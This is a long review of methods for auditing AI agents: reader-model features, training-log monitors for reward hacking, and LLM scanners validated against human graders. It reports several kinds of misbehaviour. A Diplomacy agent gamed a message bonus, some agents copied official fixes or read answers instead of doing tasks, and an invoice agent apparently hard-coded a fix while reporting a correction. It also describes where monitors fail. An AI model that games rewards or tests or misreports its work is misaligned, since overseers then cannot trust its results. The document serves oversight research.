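In one of the smaller experiments, which is directly relevant to audits, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,000 programming problems with and without a note that it was being evaluated. With the note, the share of answers that restated the problem's objective rose by 23 percentage points. A note that the model was deployed in production had a similar effect, raising the share of answers that broke the problem down systematically by 18 points. These changes may be due more to the presence of a note than to the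 mention of evaluation.

Finding hypotheses with features used between an eighth and a half as many tokens as the baselines. The difference was largest when comparing many models (3.5 million tokens versus 25 to 28 million), because the reader model processes each answer once and the resulting vectors can be reused in later comparisons. The tokens do not all require the same amount of compute, since Llama processed many of those in the feature method and Gemini 2.5 Flash processed most of those in the baselines. Dense embeddings require less compute than either method.

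### Two case studies

Jiang and colleagues also looked for features that became more frequent with every release across five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. Later models acknowledged trade-offs in more of their answers, and from GPT-4.1 onwards they began to offer personalised follow-ups. The researchers also searched for prompt and answer features that increasingly occurred together. The results suggested that newer models personify objects more when they play a character. When the researchers tested this on 185 new role-play prompts, GPT-5 personified objects in almost every answer.

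Answer length could explain part of a trend like the one in trade-offs. A feature that fires by accident on one token in 1,000 will appear in about 10% of 100-token answers and 39% of 500-token answers. The language-model judge filters out these accidents, but a longer answer also has more room for a real caveat. An auditor who wants to say that a model has become more nuanced should compare answers of similar length.

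Jiang and colleagues ran a stronger test on Tulu-3, an open model whose developers published its training data. They searched 10,000 of the training examples for links between prompts and answers. Features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts occurred together with a feature for "hope" in the answers. The cause was a stock phrase, "I hope it is correct", which came from a formatting instruction to the model that generated the data. The language-model baseline had missed this phrase.

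The researchers then wrote new prompts that varied the subject, the number of parts, and whether the problem had a character in it. Tulu-3 had learned the phrase and used it most when a problem had several parts and a character. It even used the phrase on some programming problems, where it made little sense. A comparable Llama model never used it. These results are much better evidence than the original correlation, because Tulu-3 did what the hypothesis predicted on prompts it had not seen. But the researchers needed the training data to form the hypothesis, and few developers of leading models release theirs.

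### What the features leave out

Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521 of the 65,536 features. They suggest that the other 4,015 may be missing because Goodfire removed "a significant portion of harmful features". This would be a minor loss for most research on text, but auditors are often looking for the content those features detect. If a feature is missing, two models will appear not to differ on it, and the results won't show that the feature was left out.

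The features can still detect some harmful content. In a set of internet comments, features for offensive language occurred together with features for race, gender and religion. The results of a retrieval test are more concerning. The researchers ranked texts from the Pile by how well they matched a description, and measured average precision, which is 1 when every matching text comes first. For sexually explicit text, the features scored 0.06, while dense embeddings with example phrases scored 0.44. For angry or hostile language, the scores were 0.18 and 0.46.

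These were two of the features' three worst results on that collection. Across whole collections, the features generally matched or beat the alternatives. The removals can't explain everything, because the third bad result was for questions about programming, at 0.20 against 0.76. This suggests that a reader trained on chat may do poorly at auditing coding agents.

Agents' transcripts are also much longer than the texts in these tests, which all had fewer than 2,048 tokens because Goodfire's software accepted no more. One attempt in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercises could use 2.5 million tokens, which would have to be split into more than 1,200 pieces. If a failing test is in one piece and the edit that hard-codes its answer is in another, the reader model never processes them together. Taking each feature's maximum activation across the pieces doesn't restore the connection,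 and a great many features will fire at least once in so much text. Anyone who applies the method to long transcripts, such as those of agents learning the board game Diplomacy, has to decide how to divide them and combine the results.

Labels can also be unreliable. One based on ten examples may not fit the next hundred. Jiang and colleagues compared where features fired with a language model's judgment of where the labels applied. On chat answers, the match was closer for the 70-billion-parameter reader than for one with 8 billion parameters, but it was no closer on biology abstracts or the Pile. Language models, in most cases Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the labels, merged them into hypotheses and checked the results. If the same model misinterprets a concept, the mistake can pass through every stage. A simple remedy would be for human coders who haven't seen the model's judgments to check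 a sample of the answers.

### Whether a new autoencoder finds the same features

An auditor who runs the same text through the same reader and autoencoder twice should get the same features, but training another autoencoder can change them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights. With about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both versions.

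In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at which features recur by training 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, a small older model, again changing only the seed. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were close to that average. Many reappeared nearly every time, and a smaller group almost never did.

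The unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and their labels more often described word fragments or punctuation. Removing the unstable features did little harm to the reconstruction. Together, they covered much the same region of the activations in every run, but each run divided that region differently. So the network may be detecting real structure that has no single correct division into features.

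This suggests that comparisons are fairly reliable when they rest on common features, such as offers of help, but less so for rare behaviour, where an auditor has most to gain from an unexpected discovery. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also reports that rare or context-specific features vary most between seeds, and recommends that researchers publish how stable their features are.

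Standard quality scores are a poor substitute for such a check. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For the small model Gemma-2-2B, an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features strictly matched the reference's features. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched.

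The scores are also open to question. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six measures from SAEBench, the usual test suite. Two of them failed badly, and on some settings their scores fell as training went on. When the autoencoders were similar, which one scored best on several measures changed with the training seed.

The measure closest to an auditor's work tests whether a feature's label predicts where the feature fires. Its results varied by only about 0.5% when Chanin repeated it on the same autoencoder. But Chanin could not check its validity against known features, because the artificial data that had them contained no natural language.

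A bad feature can also get a plausible label. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders were trained on models with random weights, which have learned nothing, and the features still received plausible labels.

For an audit, reproducing the conclusion matters more than finding feature 30,037 again. An auditor could repeat the comparison with a second autoencoder, and preferably a second reader model, to see whether Grok-4 still stands out for the same reasons. The larger and smaller Llama readers differed in how well their labels fitted chat answers, so the written procedure should specify the reader, along with the prompts and thresholds.

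### What a reader's feature says about the writer

The vector depends only on the text and the model reading it. If two models write the same answer word for word, they get the same vector, even if one made an honest mistake and the other was lying. The invoice agent described earlier reported that it had corrected a rounding error. An agent that really had corrected one could have written the same sentence, so the sentence's features can't be used to distinguish the two agents. Adding the edit to the text would help, as it would for a human reader. Llama has learned a good deal about code and might represent a special case for one order number differently from a general repair.

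Features can capture more than the topic of a text. When Jiang and colleagues searched for answers in which a model was stuck in a loop, dense embeddings returned texts about loops and memory problems, while features returned texts that repeated themselves. Repetition is visible in the text, but deception may not be. A feature labelled "deception" might fire because an agent is deceiving someone, or because it is summarising a spy novel or warning a customer about a fraudulent email. Even if the feature distinguished these cases perfectly, it would show only that Llama represents the text as deceptive. To find out whether the agent represented its own statement as false, an auditor would have to examine that agent's activations, which requires white-box access.

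## Following a training run through its game transcripts

An auditor can also use a reader model's features to follow a single agent as it learns. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did this with an agent learning to play the board game Diplomacy.

In Diplomacy, seven players lead the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate, then submit their orders at the same time, and nothing obliges them to keep their promises. The agent, Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B, played France. It used tools to send messages, keep a diary and submit orders. Reinforcement learning updated its weights after each batch of games, using a score called the reward.

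The researchers had 6,400 game records from two training runs. The agent kept improving in one run, but its reward levelled off in the other. The main analysis used 900 games from the successful run, 36 from each of 25 batches. A record was typically about 50,000 tokens, so the sample contained about 45 million tokens.

### From 900 games to a list of hypotheses

Yan and colleagues looked for changes in behaviour in two ways. In the first, they had Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, read the transcripts, and used a sparse autoencoder with about 262,000 features to analyse its activations. They kept only the text that the agent had written, added up each feature's activation over a game, and calculated how consistently the total rose or fell from batch to batch. A language model then described the features with the strongest trends and rated how interesting they were. Finally, the researchers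 used another prompt to group related features into what they call meta-features. One combined four features about Napoleon, empire and royal titles, because the agent increasingly wrote like an emperor.

About 60% of the features became more active over the run, perhaps partly because the agent was writing more. For the Napoleon features, the researchers counted keywords, adjusting for text length, and the counts closely matched the activations.

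In the second method, a language model condensed each game into a timeline with quotations, then summarised the 36 timelines in each batch. The model was then asked for hypotheses about what had changed between batches.

The summaries pointed to broad changes, including more aggression towards Germany, peace proposals sent just before an attack, and fewer failed attempts to submit orders. The features picked up details of the agent's language, such as ultimatums, switches into French or Italian, and garbled text.

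### Ratings by experts and tests with judge models

Three developers who had built the training environment rated 54 of these hypotheses without knowing which method had produced them. They gave a yes or no on whether each one helped them understand how the agent changed, and on whether its meaning was clear. The researchers also tested whether hypotheses helped language models tell early passages from late ones:

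| Source of hypotheses | Rated helpful | Rated clear | Significant help to judge models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.90 | 0.86 | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Meta-features | 0.85 | 0.83 | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Single features | 0.63 | 0.72 | 9 of 20 (45%) |

The hypotheses the experts preferred did worst in the second test. The rating instructions may have contributed to this mismatch, because their example of a helpful hypothesis, that the agent increasingly misleads opponents about its intentions, closely resembles one of the hypotheses from the summaries.

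In the test with judge models, each judge (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Mini or Grok 4.1 Fast) saw two 250-token passages, one from the first five batches and one from the last five, and had to say which came later. It answered once without help and once after reading a hypothesis such as "increases with training: imperial persona". A hypothesis passed if significantly more answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong. The best meta-features raised accuracy by about 50 percentage points.

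This result is much weaker than it looks because of how the researchers chose the passages. To test a hypothesis that a behaviour increased, they paired a late passage in which the feature fired with a random early one. Suppose the agent mentioned Napoleon in 2% of passages throughout training. The test would still pair a late passage about Napoleon with an early one that almost certainly didn't mention him, and a judge who had read that such mentions increase would be right nearly every time. The test shows that the description fits the passages where the feature fires, but it can't show that the behaviour became more common.

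Yan and colleagues compared this procedure with one in which both passages were random. Summaries improved by an average of 8.3 points under both procedures, and single features by 8.0 and 7.0 points respectively. This similarity is somewhat reassuring, but an 8-point gain is small, and the comparison left out the meta-features, which had the impressive results.

Single features passed at twice the rate of summaries, which is also odd because the two improved accuracy equally on average. Some of the summaries' hypotheses probably had far fewer pairs than the 50 per hypothesis given in the published table, and may have failed for that reason. With three judges, 50 pairs would make 150 answers. One hypothesis from the summaries raised accuracy by 26.7 points with a p-value of 0.653, but over 150 answers a gain of that size would be significant however the individual answers had changed. Other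 listed gains, such as 12.5 points, don't correspond to any whole number of answers out of 150.

Giving the judges a hypothesis also raised their agreement with each other from 0.04 to 0.61 on Fleiss' kappa, another chance-corrected measure. All three gave the same answer in 71% of cases, and those answers were 97% correct. Yan and colleagues take this as evidence that the hypotheses carry a real signal. But judges who read the same hint will tend to answer alike whether or not it is true, so their agreement provides little evidence beyond their accuracy, and that accuracy depends on how the researchers picked the passages.

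### The same test with people

Thirty-two volunteers took a version of the test and gave 277 answers about 18 hypotheses. Each person judged five pairs of passages without help, then the same five with a hypothesis. The change in accuracy ranged from +52 to −48 percentage points. The most useful hypothesis was that the agent increasingly divided the map into "my" territory and "yours". The hypothesis about the imperial persona also raised accuracy, by 35 points. The hypothesis about foreign languages had raised the judge models' accuracy by 34 points but lowered people's by 28. In several of its pairs, neither passage contained any foreign language.

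Of the 12 hypotheses from features, seven improved accuracy. Only one of the six from summaries did, the one about aggression towards Germany (+41).

These figures are very noisy. If about half of the 277 answers came with a hypothesis, each hypothesis had around eight answers, and the accuracy of eight guesses will often differ from the average by 18 points or more. Every published change equals the accuracy with the hypothesis minus 48%, which appears to be the overall accuracy of the unaided answers. The study had answers to the same pairs with and without a hypothesis, but this calculation doesn't compare them, so a hypothesis shown with difficult pairs would look harmful. Average accuracy across the 18 hypotheses was also about 48%, so the hypotheses made no difference overall.

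All three hypotheses about behaviour that declined scored 25% or less. To use one, a volunteer had to choose the passage with less of the behaviour, and some may have mistakenly chosen the one with more.

Even so, the experts, who knew the environment best, rated 90% of the summaries' hypotheses helpful, but volunteers mostly did worse than chance with the ones they tried. Ratings like the experts' measure face validity. An auditor who hears from a developer that a list of findings is interesting has learned very little about whether the findings are true or whether anyone could use them.

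It would be just as risky to dismiss a hypothesis because it doesn't help anyone date a 250-token passage, since it can still be true and important. "The agent is less often eliminated early" describes whole games, and a short extract will rarely show it. The hypothesis that the agent struggled less with the tool for submitting orders had the worst result, −48, yet a change in how the agent used a tool also separated the successful run from the failed one.

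### An early sign of a failing run

The two runs earned similar rewards until about step 9, when the successful one began to earn more. To see whether the transcripts differed sooner, Yan and colleagues trained a simple classifier at each step to tell from 20 features which run a game came from. By step 6 it had an AUC of at least 0.8, meaning that, given one random game from each run, it could tell which was which at least 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After step 9 it was nearly perfect.

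Almost all of this came from one feature, which fired when the agent correctly used a tool to end a phase of the game. The agent in the successful run learned to do this from step 6 onwards, and the other agent never did.

Knowing this three steps early would help a developer, but the researchers found the signal after both runs had finished, using a classifier trained on games labeled by run. Someone watching the failing run at step 6 would have seen a flat feature and had no reason to expect it to rise. The classifier also learned to tell two particular runs apart, which doesn't show that it can tell successful runs from failing ones. Two successful runs would probably diverge as well. *SimHack* (2026), a study of when models begin to exploit their rewards, notes that repeated runs with the same model, data and settings can begin at different times. To call the feature a warning sign, one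 would want to see it stay flat in several failing runs and rise in several successful ones.

A sparse autoencoder was also probably unnecessary for this. Tool calls are separate entries in the log, so a few lines of code could count how often the agent ended a phase correctly. The autoencoder might help researchers find what to count, but nobody has shown that it would have done so in time here.

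### Duplicate messages and duplicate diary entries

The second monitoring result concerns reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. The agent earned a reward of 0.02 for each message it sent during movement phases, and one feature showed that it had begun to send the same message repeatedly. While investigating this by hand, the researchers noticed that the agent was also writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. Text searches confirmed both patterns.

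Transcripts are especially useful for this kind of problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, points out that the reward goes up when a model games it, so the reward can't reveal the exploitation. It recommends saving every attempt in full, along with what each part of the reward contributed. In the Diplomacy run, a separate record of the message bonus would probably have exposed the problem without any features.

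The diary entries are the more interesting finding, because nothing in the reward would have revealed them. The conference abstract of *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes them as a new pattern, in which behaviour that earns a reward generalises to similar actions that don't. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is that two kinds of repetition rose together in one run. The agent might have become more repetitive in general, and its garbled text also increased during training. The explanation would look much stronger if the run were repeated without the message bonus and the duplicate diary entries disappeared too.

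### Giving the learned habits to an untrained model

Yan and colleagues also tested whether the behaviours they had found help an agent play better. They added ten of these behaviours, with three examples of each, to the instructions of a Qwen3 model that had not trained on the game. The model's average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65, which they report as a 14.2% improvement.

The statistics don't match the description. The paper describes ten games with the additional instructions and ten without, and reports t = 2.91 and p = 0.006. The standard deviations were 8.06 and 2.24, so with ten games in each group,

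t = (43.65 − 38.20) ÷ √(8.06²/10 + 2.24²/10) ≈ 2.06

This would just miss the usual threshold for significance. With twenty games in each group, t would be 2.91. Most likely there were forty games and the text is wrong, but the revised version of 9 February 2026 still says ten.

The experiment also can't show which behaviours helped. Two of the ten, hostility to Germany and calculated risk-taking, match hypotheses that came from the summaries, although the paper credits the meta-features. The examples were also extracts from the trained agent's games, and any thirty extracts from those games might have helped the untrained model.

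### Reading training logs from outside

The Diplomacy researchers had far better access than most outsiders could expect, with complete records from every stage of training, including the agent's reasoning. The reasoning mattered because the meta-feature with the largest gain in the test with judge models, 53 points, was the agent's habit of catching its own mistakes mid-thought ("Wait—"). An auditor who received only another model's summary of the reasoning would probably miss that habit.

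*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that has access to less information, on training runs where the researchers knew what it should find. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, using a language model to score its answers. In each run they added a hidden bonus for one irrelevant property of the answer, such as self-praise or the use of certain words. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. The researchers recorded the score with and without the bonus, so they could estimate the step at which the exploitation began.

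The monitor was a language-model agent that could sample the logs, count patterns and run code. It had access to the step, prompt, answer, total score and marking criteria, but not the bonus or the model's reasoning. It detected the problem in all six runs. The better of two versions estimated the step at which the exploitation began with an average error of 20 steps, mostly because of one run in which it set in gradually. It cost about five cents per run.

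Simpler monitors, which read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, missed three of the six runs even though they could read the model's reasoning. They judged each step separately, and a friendly closing phrase looks harmless until a reader compares early answers with late ones and sees that it has spread to nearly all of them. The more successful monitor first compared distant steps, then narrowed down when the change happened. To do the same, an auditor needs ordered logs from the whole of training, not just a sample from the end.

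Wang and colleagues also checked that people could recognise the shortcuts. Five authors labelled 120 answers without knowing which stage of training each came from. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.897, well above the customary threshold of 0.80. However, these authors had practised on shared examples, so they were not independent coders in Krippendorff's sense.

The monitor was better at dating the exploitation than at explaining it. In a run where the shortcut was self-praise, one version came within a step of the reference date but described the shortcut as a formatting template. An auditor who relied on that label would tell the developer to fix the wrong thing. The main comparison also included only the six runs with exploitation, so it doesn't measure how often the monitor raises false alarms. Each run had a single planted shortcut, usually visible in the wording.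 A model that learned to write convincing but false medical advice would be much harder to catch this way.

For behaviour that is less visible in the text, Gutenberg, a company where the lead researchers of the Diplomacy study have continued their work, is exploring whether the internals of an open "reader" model could stand in for those of a closed model. If a "deception" feature fires while the reader model processes the closed model's output, something similar may have been active in the closed model when it wrote that output. Gutenberg's first step is to measure how closely the two correspond, which it expects to vary from case to case. Until it has results, such a feature is evidence only about the reader model.

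Developers already audit their own training logs. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on two language models, describes regular checks of agents' transcripts throughout training and states that confirmed reward hacking stayed below 2% in both models' final runs. Without the logs, an outsider can't tell how much the checks missed. The developers also set the reward to zero whenever their grader confirmed a hack, but any hacks it missed kept their reward. A low rate of confirmed cases could therefore mean that the model stopped cheating or that it cheats in ways the grader doesn't detect.

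Outsiders are unlikely to get such logs easily, because the logs contain trade secrets and may also let others reproduce most of what the training achieved. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) took models from before reinforcement learning and trained them to imitate the saved attempts from a finished run, without any rewards. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the attempts from the last of 1,000 steps were enough to bring it within one percentage point of the run's final performance on three benchmarks. If the same holds for the largest models, developers would have reason to guard late training logs nearly as closely as the weights.

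Researchers without a commercial product to protect can be more open. For *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom), a team at the UK AI Security Institute trained models that learned to game their rewards, then published some of the transcripts and intermediate versions of the models. Others can test their monitors on these and compare the results with what the models do.

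## Automated scanners checked against human graders

Mohl and colleagues measured how often language-model scanners are wrong by comparing the scanners' labels with those of human graders. These scanners looked for flaws in benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, rather than for misconduct by agents. The two overlap because agents often cheat by exploiting a flaw in a test.

### How to build a scanner

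Mohl and colleagues worked with Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that can run scanners over thousands of transcripts in parallel. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, the institute built the tool with Meridian Labs, a software developer. Dubois and colleagues set out seven steps for developing a scanner, and illustrate them with agents that refused to do hacking exercises:

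1. Define the purpose. The researchers wanted to know whether they could trust the agents' test scores.
2. Collect the logs in a database. They removed incomplete runs and kept 1,247 transcripts from four models.
3. Read some of the transcripts. Agents had declined certain steps as "too dangerous". A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others.
4. Narrow the question to something a reader can recognise in a transcript, in this case whether the agent refused the task.
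5. Write the scanner. The prompt defined four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. Early versions sometimes carried on with the hacking exercise instead of grading it, so the researchers made the instructions more explicit.
6. Validate the scanner by comparing its labels with trusted ones.
7. Use the results, either to flag individual runs or to compare models statistically.

The refusal scanner's F1 score on 400 transcripts was 0.998. F1 combines the share of true cases a scanner finds with the share of its flags that are right, and a perfect scanner scores 1. However, refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and the researchers supplied the trusted labels. They also changed the definition of an indirect refusal after reviewing the results, then ran the new version on the same transcripts, so the change was not independently tested. Dubois and colleagues recommend revalidating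 the whole scanner whenever the model behind it changes.

### Four flaws and 742 graded transcripts

Mohl and colleagues looked for harder things than refusals. They wrote scanners for four flaws:

- Ground-truth access: the agent can find the answer, or something close to it, without doing the task.
- Tool failure: a tool or outside service that the task requires doesn't work.
- Answer-format ambiguity: the instructions don't specify the form of the answer, so the test may reject a correct one.
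- Guessing: there are so few plausible answers that an agent can pass by luck.

Graders and scanners both rated severity from 0 to 3. A score of 0 meant no evidence of the flaw, 1 meant ambiguous evidence, 2 meant a clear flaw, and 3 meant a flaw that changed whether the agent passed. Scores of 2 and 3 counted as flags.

Five human reviewers first graded 770 transcripts to help develop the scanners. Few of these transcripts contained clear flaws, so the researchers also created artificial flaws, for instance by removing a tool that the task needed. They then froze the scanner prompts and ran them on new transcripts, using GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as scanners. Reviewers graded 742 of these test transcripts.

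Because flaws were rare, the researchers aimed to grade 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. To correct for the uneven sampling, they weighted each graded transcript by the number of transcripts it represented. For example, if a scanner flags 100 of 1,000 transcripts and graders read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged ones, each flagged transcript they read represents four and each unflagged one represents 36. If they confirm 20 flags and find one missed case, the estimate is that the scanner caught 80 of 116 cases, or 69%. Without weighting, the estimate would be 20 of 21, or 95%.

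The table gives the weighted results. Sensitivity is the share of true cases a scanner flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases it doesn't flag. Weighted kappa measures agreement on the full 0–3 scale and, like alpha, is corrected for chance. A three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement.

| Flaw (confirmed cases) | Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 | Weighted kappa |
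|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth access (62) | GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Answer format (20) | GPT-5.4 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Guessing (19) | GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Tool failure (10) | GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
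| | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

The scanners did find real problems. In CORE-Bench, where agents rerun the code behind published research, an agent that had to report the labels in a plot read them from the plotting script without running anything. In SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of software repair tasks, an agent found the official fix in the project's history and copied it, including its comments.

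But performance ranged from good to nearly useless. GPT-5.4 found 93% of the guessable tasks, while Sonnet 4.6 found 17% of the tool failures. A single score can also mislead. GPT-5.4 missed three quarters of the answer-format cases despite a kappa of 0.74, which was high partly because kappa gives credit for near misses, such as a 1 instead of a 2. The scanner flagged 14 of the 20 cases that graders confirmed, but the six it missed represented many more unread transcripts.

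The two scanners also disagreed with each other despite having the same prompts, with a kappa of only 0.18 on tool failure. Two runs of GPT-5.4's ground-truth scanner had a kappa of 0.74, so random variation probably explains only part of the disagreement. Auditors can use this disagreement by counting a flag from either scanner, which raised sensitivity for answer format to 0.61 at a specificity of 0.87. Both models are now well behind the best, and Mohl and colleagues did little to optimise the scanners, so current scanners may do better.

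### False alarms from missing context

Many false alarms arose because the scanner did not account for the test's purpose. CORE-Bench deliberately leaves out software packages because installing them is part of the task. GPT-5.4 often labelled the resulting errors as tool failures, while Sonnet 4.6 correctly labelled them as intended. In CVE-Bench, agents are supposed to find hidden information by attacking vulnerable websites, but the scanners flagged nearly every run for ground-truth access.

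GPT-5.4 made a stranger mistake on Tau2-bench, where the agent provides customer service to a model playing a customer. In one transcript, a message gave the number of the order that contained a tablet. GPT-5.4 treated this as a leaked answer and scored it 3, while Sonnet 4.6 and the human grader both scored it 0. The scanners' developers had used no conversations of this kind when writing the prompts.

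The human graders could consult the benchmark's code and description, but the scanners had only the transcript and, in some cases, the reference solution. Dubois and colleagues advise adding such background to the scanner's prompt, but an outside auditor may not have it. Someone auditing the invoice agent, for example, might not know that the customer had asked for special treatment of one order, and would then mistake a legitimate edit for hard-coding.

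Some flaws also don't appear in the transcripts. In some of the artificial cases, the researchers gave agents the full solution and told them not to reveal it. The transcripts rarely showed clearly that the agents had it, and many agents solved the task honestly anyway. A sensitivity of 0.70 therefore means the scanner found 70% of the flaws that human readers found in the same kind of text, which may be less than 70% of the flaws that occurred.

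### Graders who could see the scanner's output

The people who graded the test transcripts could see the scanners' assessments. Dubois and colleagues recommend hiding such assessments from graders, because a grader who has just read a plausible argument for a score of 3 may find it hard to judge independently. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes this as anchoring, a bias towards the first answer that someone sees.

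Seeing a model's suggestions can make human graders much more likely to agree with it. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts assigned topics to transcripts, either alone or with a language model's suggestions. Their agreement with the model averaged 43.9% when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions.

The results of Mohl and colleagues fit this pattern. People had graded the development transcripts without seeing any scanner output, and kappa was higher on the test set than on the development set for seven of the eight combinations of scanner and flaw. One would normally expect the reverse, because the researchers had tuned the prompts on the development set. For GPT-5.4 on answer format, kappa was 0.19 on the development set and 0.74 on the test set. Anchoring may not be the whole explanation, since the two sets covered different benchmarks and the test sample contained more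 flagged runs. A simple check would be to have new graders label some of the test transcripts without seeing the scanner's output.

The graders may also have missed flaws or disagreed about them. They settled ambiguous cases together, and the published results do not compare the graders with each other. It is therefore unclear how closely a perfect scanner would agree with them.

### From a flag rate to a true rate

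Even an accurate set of human labels doesn't make the flag rate a good estimate of how common something is. The flag rate includes the true cases that the scanner catches and the non-cases that it wrongly flags:

flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to language models:

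true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose an auditor looks for hard-coded repairs with a scanner that has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.84, the same as GPT-5.4 had for ground-truth access. If 20 of 1,000 runs contain hard-coding, the scanner flags 14 of them and wrongly flags about 157 of the other 980. It flags 17% of all runs, and only 8% of those flags are correct. In the study, 39% of GPT-5.4's flags for ground-truth access were correct because that flaw was more common, appearing in about 13% of transcripts.

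The formula recovers the true rate of 2% if the auditor knows the scanner's specificity exactly, but the 95% confidence interval for specificity was 0.82 to 0.86. The corrected rate is −1.8% at 0.82, which is impossible, and 5.5% at 0.86. The data are therefore compatible with any rate of hard-coding from zero to nearly three times the true rate.

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, determines how much the correction magnifies errors. It is 0.54 in this example, so an error in the flag rate nearly doubles. For Sonnet 4.6 on tool failure it is 0.09, so the same error becomes about 11 times as large.

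Using error rates measured in another setting is even riskier. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when researchers measure a judge's accuracy on one model's answers and reuse it for another's. On biology questions, the denominator for one judge was 0.09 with answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 with answers from Qwen 2.5. When the error rates were assumed to be equal, the comparison on these questions confidently ranked the better model below the worse one.

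Auditors could easily make this mistake when comparing two versions of an agent, because a new version may write its transcripts differently. Mohl and colleagues noticed that their scanners flagged a benchmark's flaws more often when the agent tried to exploit them than when it worked in good faith. An auditor should therefore measure the scanner's errors separately for each version.

### How many clean transcripts are enough

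Auditors may also want to show that a problem is rare. If a proportion r of transcripts contains the problem and the reader's sensitivity is s, the chance of finding nothing in n random transcripts is (1 − r × s)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of r with 95% confidence, this has to be at most 0.05, so the auditor needs

n = log 0.05 ÷ log(1 − r × s)

Ruling out a rate of 5% takes 74 transcripts at a sensitivity of 0.8 and 119 at a sensitivity of 0.5. Mohl and colleagues round these to 75 for human graders and 120 for scanners. At Sonnet 4.6's sensitivity to tool failures, ruling out the same rate would take about 350 transcripts. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 6,000 at a sensitivity of 0.5.

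These numbers assume that people check and reject every flag, and that the transcripts are independent. At a specificity of 0.84, a set of 120 clean transcripts would produce about 19 false alarms to check.

The auditor also has to know the sensitivity, which takes the most work to measure because only confirmed cases count toward it. If a scanner finds half of 100 confirmed cases, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points. With ten cases, it is about 31 points. To collect 100 cases, people would have to read about 1,000 transcripts if cases occur in 10% of them, or about 5,000 if they occur in 2%.

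Mohl and colleagues aimed for 100 cases of each of four flaws but confirmed only 62, 20, 19 and 10, even after grading extra flagged transcripts. GPT-5.4's sensitivity to tool failures was estimated at 0.74 but could be anywhere from 0.42 to 1.00. At 0.42, ruling out a 5% rate of tool failures would take about 140 transcripts instead of 80.

### Correcting machine labels with a small expert sample

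Auditors can avoid borrowed error rates by having experts label a random sample of the transcripts under audit. One method, prediction-powered inference, measures how far the scanner's flag rate is off in that sample and subtracts the difference from the flag rate in the rest:

estimated rate = flag rate in the unread transcripts − (flag rate in the sample − experts' rate in the sample)

Suppose the scanner flags 17.1% of 10,000 runs that nobody has read. Experts read another 500, chosen at random, and find hard-coding in 10 of them (2%), while the scanner flags 85 (17%). The scanner overstates the rate by 15 percentage points in this sample, so subtracting 15 points from 17.1% gives an estimate of 2.1%. This estimate is correct on average no matter how inaccurate the scanner is.

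Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that it is also more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction when both use the same data. By their formulas, the standard error in this example is about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 3.1. But the experts' 500 labels alone give an estimate of 2.0% with a standard error of 0.6 points, so adding the 10,000 machine labels made the estimate less precise.

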